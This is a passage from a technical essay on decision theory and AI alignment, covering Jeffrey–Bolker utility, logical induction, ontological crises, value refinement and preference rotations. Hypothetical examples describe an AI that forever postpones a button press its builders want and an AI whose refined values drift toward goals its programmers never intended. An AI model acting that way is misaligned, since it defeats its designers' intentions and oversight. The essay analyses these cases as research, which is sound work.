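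The desirability of the agent's situation is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, so the agent can't compute even the first number it needs. It can run more programs to get better lower bounds, but it never knows how close they are. Watching the button doesn't help either. If sₙ is its credence, before the first day, that a press will come within n days, then after n days without a press, its credence that one will ever come is (Ω − sₙ) / (1 − sₙ). It can compute sₙ exactly, so if it could compute this fraction, it could also compute Ω.

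Some choices remain easy. If the agent can press the button itself today, it should, because 20Ω − 10 is less than 10 whatever Ω is. The choice is harder if someone offers the agent a sure benefit worth x to give up its stake in the button. No program can answer correctly for every x, since its answers would be enough to compute Ω.

Kosoy's device is artificial, but similar difficulties arise in ordinary probability theory. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, constructed two quantities whose joint distribution is computable, but the distribution of one given the other encodes the halting problem. A simpler example in *Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited* (2016), like Kosoy's device, uses a computable sequence of rising numbers with an uncomputable limit. An agent with an ordinary utility function that updates on evidence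 can therefore face uncomputable expectations too. Ackerman and colleagues also proved that conditional distributions are computable in many common models, such as those whose measurements contain sufficiently smooth independent noise. An agent whose evidence is always a little noisy may thus avoid the problem they describe, but noise doesn't help Kosoy's agent, because it cannot learn Ω from any finite amount of evidence, however exact.

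Demski traced the difficulty to countable additivity, the rule that the credence that one of infinitely many mutually incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of their separate credences. An agent can't check this rule by looking at finitely many of its credences, and Demski said that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework doesn't impose it. An agent not bound by the rule could pick a credence for "a press will come" that is at least as high as the daily credences require.

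This is right about averaging but wrong about Bolker's axioms. An agent could have Demski's credences for the separate days, which add up to 0.5, but have credence 0.9 that a press will come and 0.1 that it won't. As n grows, the desirability of "the first press comes within n days, or never" rises towards (0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) / 0.6, or about 6.7. These propositions converge to one that is certain to be true, since a press comes on some day or never, and that has desirability 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Any proposition with desirability 7 would rank below the limit but above every member of the sequence, which Bolker's continuity axiom forbids. An agent can give up countable additivity to make its credences computable, but Bolker's theorem then no longer applies to it.

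### Utility as something to estimate

Demski's preferred version uses logical induction instead of Bolker's axioms. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed it in *Logical Induction* (2016) as a theory of uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory does not allow such uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so the laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

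The classic defence of those laws is that an agent who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the agent hasn't worked out can also take its money. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore restrict the bookmaker. They treat each mathematical sentence as a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and the agent's credence as the price at which it will buy or sell. A separate process proves theorems one after another, while programs called traders bet against the agent's prices. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time (roughly, efficient) trader can earn unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the choice of polynomial time isn't crucial.

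Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. For any trader, there are prices at which it can't gain by trading. The algorithm combines the traders into one, adding more each day, and sets such prices for the combined trader. If efficient programs can't predict the digits of π, its credence that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10 per cent as n grows. Its credences obey the laws of probability in the limit, though not on any given day. The algorithm is far too slow to use, its guarantees concern only the long run, and it makes no decisions.

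Demski applies the same standard to value. The agent may revise its expectations in any way, as long as no easily computed strategy can exploit them. Utility becomes what *Logical Induction* calls a logically uncertain variable, which the agent estimates as it might estimate an unknown digit of π. No function from worlds to numbers has to underlie the estimate. In the market picture, traders deal in shares of utility and bet on what the shares will be worth if the agent presses and if it doesn't. The shares may pay out as rewards arrive. If they never pay out, they trade like collectors' items, although the market still makes their prices consistent over time. Kosoy was unconvinced, because Demski had sketched this theory without proving that an agent built on it behaves well.

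With the original payoffs, the agent presses the button at once, since any doubt about pressing later makes waiting worse. This can change if the payoff for pressing grows over time. Suppose pressing is worth 10 on the first day and 50 per cent more each day after that, so 15 on the second day and 22.5 on the third. With Demski's original credences, waiting on the first day has a desirability of only about 3.3, so the agent still presses. But if it stays 90 per cent sure that it will press later, waiting on the first day is worth at least 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 10 = 12.5, against 10 for pressing. On the second day, waiting is worth at least 19.25, against 15. Waiting remains better on every later day, so the agent never presses the button.

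An agent with countably additive credences can't stay 90 per cent sure that it will eventually press. As long as it gives some credence to never pressing, its credence in an eventual press tends to zero as days pass without a press, as in the table, because the credence left for later days shrinks to nothing. By contrast, Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor (an agent whose prices meet the criterion) settles on a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in any sentence that nobody can prove or refute. So if the agent never presses and no proof of this exists, its credence in an eventual press stays above some positive number, which the criterion doesn't require to be small. If a proof did exist, the agent's credence in a later press would fall to zero and it would press.

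No better algorithm could remove the problem altogether. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that three attractive conditions on credences are incompatible, namely that they are computable, that they are consistent in the limit, and that credence in a general claim approaches certainty as the agent sees all its instances. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed the third condition. "The agent never presses the button" is a general claim with one instance for each day, so a computable agent that is consistent in the limit must fail to learn some claims of this form, however long it watches. Kosoy's example gives up computability instead. Countable additivity ensures that the agent would learn from the endless zeros, but it can't compute how much.

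Demski accepts that a logical inductor could put off pressing the button forever, and regards its belief that it will eventually press it as coherent. He compares this to belief in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number and which the usual axioms of arithmetic can't rule out. In effect, the agent expects to press the button after a nonstandard number of days. He considers this an alignment problem because the people who built the system might object strongly, and he asks what feedback from people could prevent the mistake.

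### Putting the worlds back

The Jeffrey–Bolker framework starts without worlds, but mathematicians can construct them from its propositions. An ultrafilter is a set of propositions that contains exactly one of A and "not A" for every A, contains "A and B" whenever it contains both, and contains everything that its members imply. It is, in effect, a complete and consistent description of how things could be. For example, suppose each proposition is about finitely many digits of an infinite string. No single proposition settles all the digits, but each ultrafilter corresponds to one whole string. Ultrafilters can therefore serve as worlds, and each proposition becomes the set of ultrafilters that contain it.

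The next step is to find a utility for each of these worlds. The quantity v(A), credence times desirability, adds up across incompatible propositions, as credence does. If all desirabilities lie between −M and M, v(A) can never be larger in size than M × P(A). The Radon–Nikodym theorem, a standard result about measures, then supplies a function u on the artificial worlds such that D(A) is the average of u over A, weighted by credence. Any two functions that do this differ only on a set of worlds with credence zero. (The theorem in its simplest form needs v to be positive, which adding M to every desirability ensures.)

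Without the bound on desirability, there may be no utility function u on the histories that reproduces an agent's attitudes. Imagine a gambler who stakes 1 on a fair coin and doubles her money with each win until she loses everything. After n wins her position has a desirability of 2ⁿ, and after any loss it is 0. These values obey averaging for all propositions about finitely many tosses, since 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1. But u has to be 0 for every endless history that contains a loss, and the one history without a loss has credence zero. The average of u is therefore 0, while her starting position has a desirability of 1.

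In the button case, u is the function we started from, and we can see the desirabilities approach it. As days pass without a press, the desirability of the agent's situation falls from 0 to −3.3, −6 and −7.8, and on towards −10, the utility of never pressing.

If the stock of propositions includes "a press will come", there is an extra artificial world in which a press comes but not on day 1, day 2, or any other day. Any finite set of these statements is consistent, so together they belong to an ultrafilter. This world is the impossible string from Demski's alternative notation. On this description, the agent with credence 0.9 in an eventual press but only 0.5 spread over the days is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that gives credence 0.4 to the impossible world. Its utility function is also computable, because a program need only check whether the world contains "a press will come".

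Demski suggested in the discussion of his post that the two frameworks may describe the same minds overall but differ in which computable minds they describe. He argued that computable credences and a computable utility function give computable desirabilities, but that the reverse need not hold. He said he hadn't shown this in detail, and had heard of a conversion through ultrafilters but hadn't seen it. The button is weak evidence for his claim, since adding one proposition makes the utility function computable.

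The mathematics of the Radon–Nikodym theorem provides stronger evidence. Hoyrup, Rojas and Weihrauch (2011), in *Computability of the Radon-Nikodym derivative*, proved that no general method computes u from P and v. Applying their construction to the list of programs that halt gives a concrete example. A dart lands on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into infinitely many stretches, one for each program. If a program never halts, u is 1/2 throughout its stretch. If it halts, u alternates between 1 and 0 in strips that are narrower the later the program appears on the list.

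The agent can compute the desirability of any interval between binary fractions by following the list for a limited time, because any program that appears later has strips so narrow that they average exactly 1/2 over the interval. But a program that approximated u would reveal which stretches have strips, and so which programs halt.

Demski's claim is therefore correct if worlds may contain only what the agent's own propositions settle, but adding one more proposition defeats this example too. We can rescale the desirabilities to lie between 0 and 1 and introduce the proposition "things turn out well", whose credence given any proposition A is D(A). These credences are consistent because desirabilities obey the averaging rule. If utility is 1 when things turn out well and 0 otherwise, its expected value given A is D(A), and a program can compute the utility by checking one fact. Any agent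 with computable credences and bounded, computable desirabilities therefore has the same attitudes to its original propositions as some agent with a computable utility function. This requires a fact about how good the world is that the other facts leave open, which reductive utility doesn't allow.

Someone who argues only that an advanced AI will act as if it had some utility function can therefore accept nearly all of Demski's case. The argument is harder to defend if it also requires that the function take physical states as input, or that the AI could evaluate it. The rebuilt function also depends on the set of propositions it was built from. When the agent acquires a new concept, its old artificial worlds split into more specific ones, and the function needs a value for each.

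## The diamond maximiser whose physics changes

Suppose programmers build an AI to make as much diamond as possible. Writers on alignment use this goal as a test case because diamond seems easy to define. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The imaginary AI has unlimited computing power, a processor that stands outside the world it acts on, and no other agents like itself to deal with. The remaining problem is to connect the goal to the AI's model of the world.

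The AI's first model describes each state as a list of atoms, with their elements, positions and bonds, and the utility function calculates the amount of diamond from that list. Then the AI discovers quantum mechanics and replaces its model. A state is now a wave function spread over every possible arrangement of particles, and it contains no list of atoms. The utility function is defined only on lists of atoms, so it is undefined for these new states.

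Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this situation an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model contains. His example was an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. He considered giving the agent a goal about its own inputs, which stay the same when its model of physics changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, avoids the crisis in this way by maximising its reward signal. But an agent's builders care about what it does to the world. The signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may find ways to manipulate it.

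### Mapping the new states onto the old ones

De Blanc's attempted solution keeps the old utility function and translates the new states into old ones. Each new state gets a probability distribution over old states, and its utility is the average utility of those old states. The difficulty is choosing the distributions.

He worked with models that have finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and that state produces an observation. He wanted the translation to depend only on how states behave, not on their labels, and to be nearly one-to-one when the two models nearly agree. He therefore looked for a pair of translations, one from new to old and one from old to new. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the prediction back should give a result close to the new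 model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should lead the agent to expect the same observations. He measured each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and chose the translations with the smallest total.

In his test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The program started from random translations and improved them in small steps, reaching several different stopping points. The table gives the best result of ten runs.

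| New square | Old square it translates to | Utility if the goal is the old right end | Utility if the goal is the old third square | Chance of returning to itself after translation there and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.496 | 0.276 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.715 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, which de Blanc thought was the intuitive answer. He thought the square just before the end was also faintly plausible, since that is where the fourth square used to be. The method favours the end because the agent can see when it has reached it.

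I have added the fourth column, which follows from his numbers, to show a less convenient goal.

If the agent had wanted to stand on the old third square, it would now go to the fourth. The new middle square would be worth about half as much, because the translation doesn't determine which old square it corresponds to. De Blanc noted that translating there and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true of the end squares, but the middle square comes back as one of its neighbours more than 70 per cent of the time.

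De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It covers only finite models with the same actions and observations, and it is too slow for large ones. It doesn't cover cases where the agent gets new sensors, or where the new model uses shorter time steps or continuous quantities. It also matches states only by how they behave, so nothing in it favours the translation that the programmers would endorse. He suggested that a single model might be better, with utilities for only some of its states and the agent generalising to the rest. This is closer to the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, in which "matter is made of atoms" is a proposition like any other.

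### Splitting "more diamond"

A Jeffrey–Bolker agent can value the proposition "there is more diamond" directly, without computing its value from a list of atoms, and can keep valuing it at 10 while its physics changes. It needs credences that relate the new physics to diamond, such as how likely there is to be diamond if the wave function has a certain form. The translation problem becomes a question about belief, although experiments may not settle it. For example, the AI can't determine by measurement whether a carbon crystal with a few silicon atoms still counts as diamond.

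New physics also brings new distinctions. Suppose the AI learns that carbon has two stable isotopes, carbon-12 and the slightly heavier carbon-13, and thinks that any extra diamond is 99 per cent likely to be of the first kind and 1 per cent likely to be of the second. (Real diamonds mix the two, but a clean split keeps the arithmetic short.) If "more diamond" is still worth 10, averaging requires that

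0.99 × D(carbon-12 diamond) + 0.01 × D(carbon-13 diamond) = 10.

To satisfy this equation, the values of carbon-12 and carbon-13 diamond could be 10 and 10, 10.1 and 0.1, or 9 and 109. If we also require every kind of diamond to be worth between 0 and 20, the value of carbon-12 diamond must lie between about 9.9 and 10.1, but carbon-13 diamond is so rare that its value can still be anything from 0 to 20.

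This matters because the AI can change how common each isotope is. If its values are 9 and 109, it would put its effort into separating isotopes, although it had earlier seemed to want only diamond. If its values are 10.1 and 0.1 and it builds a factory that is equally likely to produce either kind, "more diamond" is worth only 5.1. The AI hasn't changed its mind about either isotope, but the original 10 depended partly on the mixture of isotopes in nature.

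A rule that new distinctions never matter would give both parts a value of 10. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* builds this answer into the goal by counting any nucleus with six protons as carbon, however many neutrons it has. That works for isotopes, but suppose the AI splits "more diamond" into diamond made from ordinary carbon and diamond made from the carbon in people's bodies, again with credences of 0.99 and 0.01. The programmers would want values more like 20.2 and −1,000, which also average to about 10 but break the rule.

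Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, calls the general problem model splintering. He starts from a similar rule, under which any situation that the old model covered keeps its old reward in the finer model. The rule doesn't settle the reward for situations the old model didn't cover. If every diamond in training was both hard and made of carbon, a reward for hardness and a reward for carbon fit the training equally well, but they would give different results for a hard crystal without carbon. Armstrong proposes that an AI should look for such differences and, when it finds one, act cautiously or ask people what they want. His proposal identifies when a choice among possible values is needed, but someone still has to make it.

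### Refining values before acting

Philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for cases where an agent comes to entertain propositions it had never considered. Bradley distinguished refinement, which splits propositions the agent already has, from expansion, which adds new possibilities. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) extended the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to include refinement and asked whether refinement is worthwhile.

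In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange together. Each thinks they can either divide it or fight over it, and that whatever one gains the other loses. Then they think harder about what "divide the orange" could mean. The arborist wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind, for pastries. If the arborist takes the seeds and the baker takes the rind, both do better than they expected from dividing it.

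Bolker's ideal agent can't have this experience. Its stock of propositions is atomless, and it already has an attitude to every way of dividing an orange. London and Mohseni therefore describe a limited agent that has only part of the full stock. It refines an act A by splitting it into "A and B₁" and "A and B₂", where B₁ and B₂ are propositions it hadn't thought about. Beforehand it doesn't know what values u₁ and u₂ it will give to the two versions, or what share q of A's probability will go to the first, but it has probabilities for the possible results. They require these to satisfy a refinement reflection principle:

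U(A) = the expected value of q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂.

Here U denotes desirability. The agent's present value for A must equal the value it expects A to have after reflection, so the agent can't expect reflection to show that A is better than it now thinks. This constrains the result less than the equation for isotopes did. The AI may end up valuing both kinds of diamond at 12, if it had thought it equally likely to end up valuing both at 8.

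Their main theorem is that refining the best available act, A, has strictly positive expected value if it uses no resources and the agent thinks the two versions of A might differ in value. An agent that chooses A gets the weighted average of the versions' values, u₁ and u₂, while an agent that has refined A can choose the larger. Suppose the diamond-making AI thinks it equally likely that it will value the isotopes at 10 and 10 or at 10.1 and 0.1. Making diamond is worth 10 to it in either case. After refining, it can choose the better isotope, so it expects to get (10 + 10.1) / 2 = 10.05. If refining uses resources and each round has a smaller expected gain than the one before, the agent should continue as long as the expected gain is at least the value of the resources used.

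The theorem applies only if the agent can choose between the versions, because the gain comes from finer control. If B₁ and B₂ are "the sixth egg is good" and "the sixth egg is rotten", splitting "break the egg into the bowl" doesn't let the cook choose to break a good one. The agent also measures the gain by the values it ends up with. An AI sure to settle on values of 9 and 109 satisfies the reflection principle, and its expected gain from refining is 99, far more than it would gain by settling on any values its programmers had in mind. So the theorem gives an agent a reason to refine its values, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to trust the results.

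London and Mohseni conclude that an agent should treat its utility function as provisional, and that rational choice has two stages, "refine, then maximize". This weakens the usual picture of a capable agent pursuing a fixed function, but only for an agent whose function is too coarse for the choices it faces. Once further refining is no longer worthwhile, the agent maximises its utility function in the ordinary way.

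Some of the paper's formulas before the theorem need care, because they measure the gain from refining by comparing options on P × U, credence times desirability. Jeffrey–Bolker ranks options by U alone, as do the theorem and its proof. Suppose making diamond is worth 10 and the agent is 50 per cent sure it will do it, so P × U is 5. If it splits the act by isotope and values both kinds at 10, the products are 4.95 and 0.05. The best option now scores lower, although only the description has changed. Because P × U adds up across incompatible propositions, this comparison would make refinement look harmful whenever both versions have positive value and the total stays the same.

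A footnote on uniqueness is also narrower than Bolker's theorem. It allows only changes to the zero and unit of utility, with a matching change of scale in P, whereas Bolker's theorem also allows credence and desirability to change together. The same ranking can therefore satisfy the reflection principle with one choice of P and U and violate it with another, unless the agent's probabilities for the results of refining change as well.

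The treatment of credence also has a gap. Under Bradley's account, awareness growth leaves the ratios between old credences unchanged, a condition known as reverse Bayesianism. London and Mohseni relax this by letting the agent revise its credence in A on reflection and then rescale all its credences to sum to 1. They say their principles satisfy Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson's condition that an agent's present credence should equal the credence it expects to have later. But rescaling changes the average. If the agent's credence in A is 0.5 and it expects to revise this to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, rescaling turns these into 0.375 and about 0.583, which average about 0.479. The main theorem still holds, because it uses only the values and the share q.

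### Two people who refine

More information can hurt a player in a game, because opponents respond to it. London and Mohseni argue that refining values helps even there. They start with a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each player has two acts, and in equilibrium both choose at random. One player then splits an act into two versions, whose payoffs differ from the original's by amounts that average zero. Sometimes both players prefer the same version, and the worse one drops out of play. Under their theorem, the players' combined payoff in the best equilibrium after the split is positive on average. The theorem doesn't guarantee that each player gains, and it doesn't apply to chess or poker, whose rules keep the game zero-sum however finely the players describe their moves.

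The theorem's stated conditions are too weak for this conclusion, because they require only that the changes in the two players' payoffs are not perfectly opposed. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and she wins 10 from him if the coins match and loses 10 to him if they don't. Both show heads half the time. She then discovers two ways of showing heads, one of which gives her 1 more than before and the other 1 less. The better one for her lowers his payoff by 3 with probability 0.9 and raises it by 3 with probability 0.1, and the other does the reverse. She always uses the better one when she shows heads, and she still shows heads half the time, because the change in his payoff is the same whatever he shows. Their combined payoff is on average 0.5 × [0.9 × (1 − 3) + 0.1 × (1 + 3)] = −0.7. The proof assumes that the changes are not negatively correlated, which excludes such cases.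 This assumption is reasonable for the arborist and the baker, but not for rivals who tend to want opposite things.

The bargaining result fits the orange example better. In John Nash's account of bargaining, two people settle on the deal that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. If the arborist and the baker can only cut the orange, each gets half, worth 1/2, and the product is 1/4. If they can divide the seeds and rind separately, and each cares about only one of them, both get everything they want, so each payoff doubles to 1 and the product is 1. In less extreme cases, the new deals never lower the product, and they raise it when the two people weigh the parts differently. A higher product means a higher average gain, so if the parts are equally valuable and neither person has an advantage, each can expect to do better, and the gain grows as their priorities differ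 more.

Refinement may also help with conflicts within a single agent. If one act is more honest and another more compassionate, the agent may find a version of the first that is best on both counts, so it doesn't have to weigh honesty against compassion. London and Mohseni show only that this has some chance of happening, as long as the agent hasn't ruled it out.

### When a concept disappears

Carbon-13 diamond is still diamond. A refinement like this keeps the old proposition and adds detail, but scientific change sometimes discards a concept altogether. Most eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. Their successors explained burning by oxygen and stopped believing in phlogiston.

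Suppose an AI of that period values "this flask contains phlogiston" at 10 and "it doesn't" at 2, with a credence of 0.5 in each, so its situation is worth 6. It then becomes certain that phlogiston doesn't exist. The first proposition now has credence zero, so its desirability is undefined, and the AI's situation is worth 2. The AI can split "the flask contains no phlogiston" into propositions about oxygen, whose values have to average 2, but the 10 doesn't constrain them. The framework still gives an answer, which is the value the AI had already assigned to a world without phlogiston. But the AI assigned that value when it knew nothing about oxygen, and it is a single number for everything such a world might contain.

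London and Mohseni exclude this case by assuming the agent is certain that reflection won't show the act to be impossible. They can handle expansion by giving the agent a catch-all proposition, such as "I do something I haven't thought of yet", and splitting it, but they have no corresponding method for a proposition that drops out. The agent's values can survive such a change if it also assigned value to propositions that both theories share, such as "a candle burns for a long time in this flask". Whether it did depends on how its designers set up its goals.

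An AI that tries to serve people may face this problem with their concepts instead of its own. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) pointed out that people mostly value things they infer and never directly observe, such as other people's happiness. Statisticians call these latent variables. Some correspond to patterns that any good model of the world would find, as "tree" probably does, but others correspond to nothing. If someone cares about the happiness of ghosts, an AI that adopts her model of the world will make bad predictions, while an AI that uses a better model will have nothing in it that matches what she cares about. Wentworth suggested treating the person's model and the AI's model as languages and looking for a faithful translation where one exists.

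Demski (2021), in a follow-up also called *The Pointers Problem*, gave the example of people who want to eliminate depression and think of it as one thing. An AI might understand it as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single variable behind them. The AI shouldn't convince people that depression is cured or go back to their cruder model. Demski thought translation was nearly right, but he wanted the standard to come from the people the AI is helping. They can believe that a brilliant psychiatrist judges depression better than they do without understanding her theory, and they could come to believe the same of an AI. He proposed that the AI pursue people's values using models that, according to their own beliefs, keep good track of what they care about.

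On Demski's account, ghosts are no problem for someone who already knows how she would feel if they didn't exist, like the AI with a settled value for a world without phlogiston. The harder case is someone who justifies honesty, diligence and family loyalty by the wishes of her ancestors' ghosts, and who wouldn't trust her own reaction to learning that there are none. She might keep her values and drop the explanation, keep only what never depended on ghosts, such as pleasure and beauty, or try to work out which values she would have come to hold anyway. Averaging is compatible with all three reactions, so it doesn't help her choose. The reflection principle doesn't help either, because it ties her present values to the ones she expects to have later, and she doubts that those would be good. One commenter replied that most people's values don't depend on any one concept, so someone who stopped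 believing in ghosts would go on protecting her family. This is probably true of people, but an AI built around a single concept, such as diamond, would have no other values to guide it.

### Keeping the utility function

In her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy agreed that the problem of changing ontologies is real. She also thought that stating a goal in terms of human welfare or paperclips is more natural than stating it in terms of quantum fields. But she argued that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework is neither sufficient nor necessary to solve the problem.

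A sufficient theory would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and explain how observations change their desirabilities. Someone would then have to prove that the resulting agent behaves well, and her doubts about Demski's use of logical induction apply here too. London and Mohseni's account of refinement provides a rule for one kind of change and a theorem about it, which is a small part of what she asked for. It doesn't determine which new values the agent should adopt, and the isotope example suggests that consistency alone can't determine them.

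Kosoy's evidence that the framework isn't necessary is her own theory, set out with Appel in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. It describes agents whose hypotheses may each have a different ontology of physical states. The hypotheses all share a set of computations, meaning programs and their results. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe is running under a given hypothesis. The agent's utility function is about those computations, so it still applies when the AI's physics changes from atoms to wave functions.

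An infra-Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it judges a plan by its worst expected result across the set. The bridge transform breaks down with a single distribution, because it then implies that more or less every program is always running.

The theory requires a condition called the monotonicity principle, under which an additional computation running in the universe can never make things worse for the agent. People's preferences don't seem to be like this. If suffering is a computation, an agent that satisfies the principle can't prefer that it not happen. Kosoy regards this as the strongest objection to the theory, and has said that every way around it she knows of requires accepting something strange. The theory does support her narrower claim that a utility function can survive a change of physics. It doesn't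 suit diamonds well, though, because the programmers would have to say which computations amount to a diamond, and a sufficiently detailed simulation of a crystal would probably run the same ones.

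## Two paths and two worlds: one set of preferences, several sets of beliefs

Averaging did not tell the diamond-making AI how to value a distinction it had never considered. A different problem remains even when an agent has ranked every proposition. Its ranking usually fits several pairs of credences and desirabilities, so an observer can't identify a unique pair from it. Demski gave an example in 2018.

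A traveller at a fork in the road thinks she is equally likely to be in Left World or Right World. In Left World, the left path leads to a rich and generous city, worth 1 to her, and the right path leads to badlands full of bandits, worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village, worth 0.5, and the left path leads to a swamp, worth −0.5. She has credence 0.5 that she will go left, whichever world she is in. The left path then has a desirability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, and the right path −0.25, so she goes left.

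### Propositions as arrows

We can draw each proposition as an arrow from the origin of a graph. The horizontal coordinate of the arrow's tip is the proposition's credence P, and the vertical coordinate is v, its credence times its desirability. The arrow's slope is therefore the desirability D = v / P, so of any two propositions, the traveller prefers the one whose arrow points further anticlockwise.

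The arrow for the disjunction of two incompatible propositions is the sum of their arrows. "I go left in Left World" is the arrow (0.25, 0.25), and "I go left in Right World" is (0.25, −0.125). Their sum is (0.5, 0.125), the arrow for "I go left", which has slope 0.25. Adding arrows this way is equivalent to the averaging rule.

If we turn the whole graph through some angle, no arrow overtakes another, and the sum of two turned arrows is still the turned sum. The new graph therefore obeys averaging and gives the same ranking, but every arrow has a new credence and a new slope. This is a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation. A turn of 30 degrees anticlockwise changes the coordinates to

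P′ = 0.866P − 0.5v and v′ = 0.5P + 0.866v.

The arrow (0.25, 0.25) becomes about (0.092, 0.342), so the city's desirability is now 3.73. The new credences for the four combinations sum to 0.866. Dividing both coordinates of every arrow by 0.866 makes the credences sum to 1 without changing any slope.

| Proposition | Credence before | Desirability before | Credence after | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
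| Left path, Left World (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.106 | 3.73 |
| Right path, Left World (badlands) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.394 | −0.27 |
| Left path, Right World (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.322 | 0.06 |
| Right path, Right World (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 1.51 |
| Left path | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.428 | 0.97 |
| Right path | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.572 | 0.29 |

The traveller still goes left, but for different reasons. She now thinks that if she goes left, she is probably in Right World, with credence 0.322 / 0.428, or about 0.75. That is bad news about the left path, but the stakes in Left World have grown to make up for it. The gap between the two paths there has risen from 2 to 4, while in Right World it has risen only from 1 to about 1.45. (Demski's post gives the last figure as 0.9, but his starting numbers give 1.45.)

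One reader asked how the choice of path could be correlated with a hidden fact about the world. Demski agreed that this was peculiar, and said he had misjudged how a rotation changes credences until he worked out the example. He still considered the result a consequence of the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms. Savage's axioms exclude it, but he thought they cheated to do so.

### How far the graph can turn

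After we turn the graph, every credence must still be positive, so every arrow must still point to the right. The arrow for the city, the traveller's best prospect, starts at 45 degrees above the horizontal, so we can turn the graph anticlockwise by any angle less than 45 degrees. If we turned it by exactly 45 degrees, the city would have zero credence and infinite desirability. Garrabrant prefers a version of the theory that allows infinite values of one sign but not both.

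The general rule is simpler if we give a certain proposition desirability zero, as the traveller's numbers already do. Broome shows that the permitted changes are then

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + cD(A)) and D′(A) = aD(A) / (1 + cD(A)),

where a is positive and 1 + cD(A) is positive for every A. The number a only changes the unit of desirability. The number c changes the beliefs. Turning the traveller's graph by 30 degrees corresponds to c = −0.577, apart from a shift in the zero of desirability. It makes good prospects less probable and bad ones more probable.

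If desirabilities have no upper bound, any negative c makes 1 + cD(A) negative for some proposition A. If they have no lower bound, any positive c does the same. So when desirabilities are unbounded both above and below, c must be zero and the credences are unique. Otherwise, an agent that isn't indifferent to everything always has other credences that fit its preferences.

A rotation can make bounded desirabilities unbounded without changing the agent's preferences, so unbounded desirabilities need not indicate extreme wants. Suppose an agent's desirabilities get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it, and never fall below −1. Setting c = −1 turns D into D / (1 − D), which has no upper limit. Broome remarks that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey gave a clear account of what an agent with desirabilities unbounded in both directions would be like, which makes it hard to guess whether any exist.

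### Wants and beliefs in the same choices

Suppose an AI system keeps avoiding an action that might cause an accident. It may think the accident is likely, or it may think the accident is unlikely but very bad. An overseer would want to know which, because better information might change the system's behaviour in the first case but not in the second. Preferences between propositions do not always distinguish these cases. Someone who knew the traveller's ranking of every proposition couldn't tell whether the city was worth 1 or 3.73 to her, or whether she thought going left was evidence of Right World.

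Watching her learn would not distinguish the two descriptions either. After she learns E, she prefers A to B if she previously ranked "A and E" above "B and E". These propositions have the same order under both descriptions, so both predict the same change of preference after any evidence.

Rotation preserves the preference ranking. It also preserves the ratio between the credences of two equally ranked propositions, because the formula multiplies both credences by the same number. Left World and Right World are each ranked equally with the proposition that is certain to be true, so each keeps a credence of 0.5. We can say that the traveller prefers the village to the swamp, but not that she cares twice as much about choosing the right path in Left World as in Right World, since that ratio is 2 in one description and about 2.75 in the other.

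Even comparisons of likelihood can change. The traveller first thinks she is as likely to go left as right, and after the rotation she thinks going right is more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* explain that whenever the credences change, at least one such comparison must change too. On an infinite set of propositions like Bolker's, two probability functions are the same if they agree on which of any two propositions is more probable.

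Someone observing an AI usually has less information than Bolker's theorem assumes. The theorem starts from preferences between all propositions, including those the agent cannot bring about, which Demski counted as a drawback. A bystander sees only that the traveller went left, which is consistent with every rotation of her preferences and with many other preferences.

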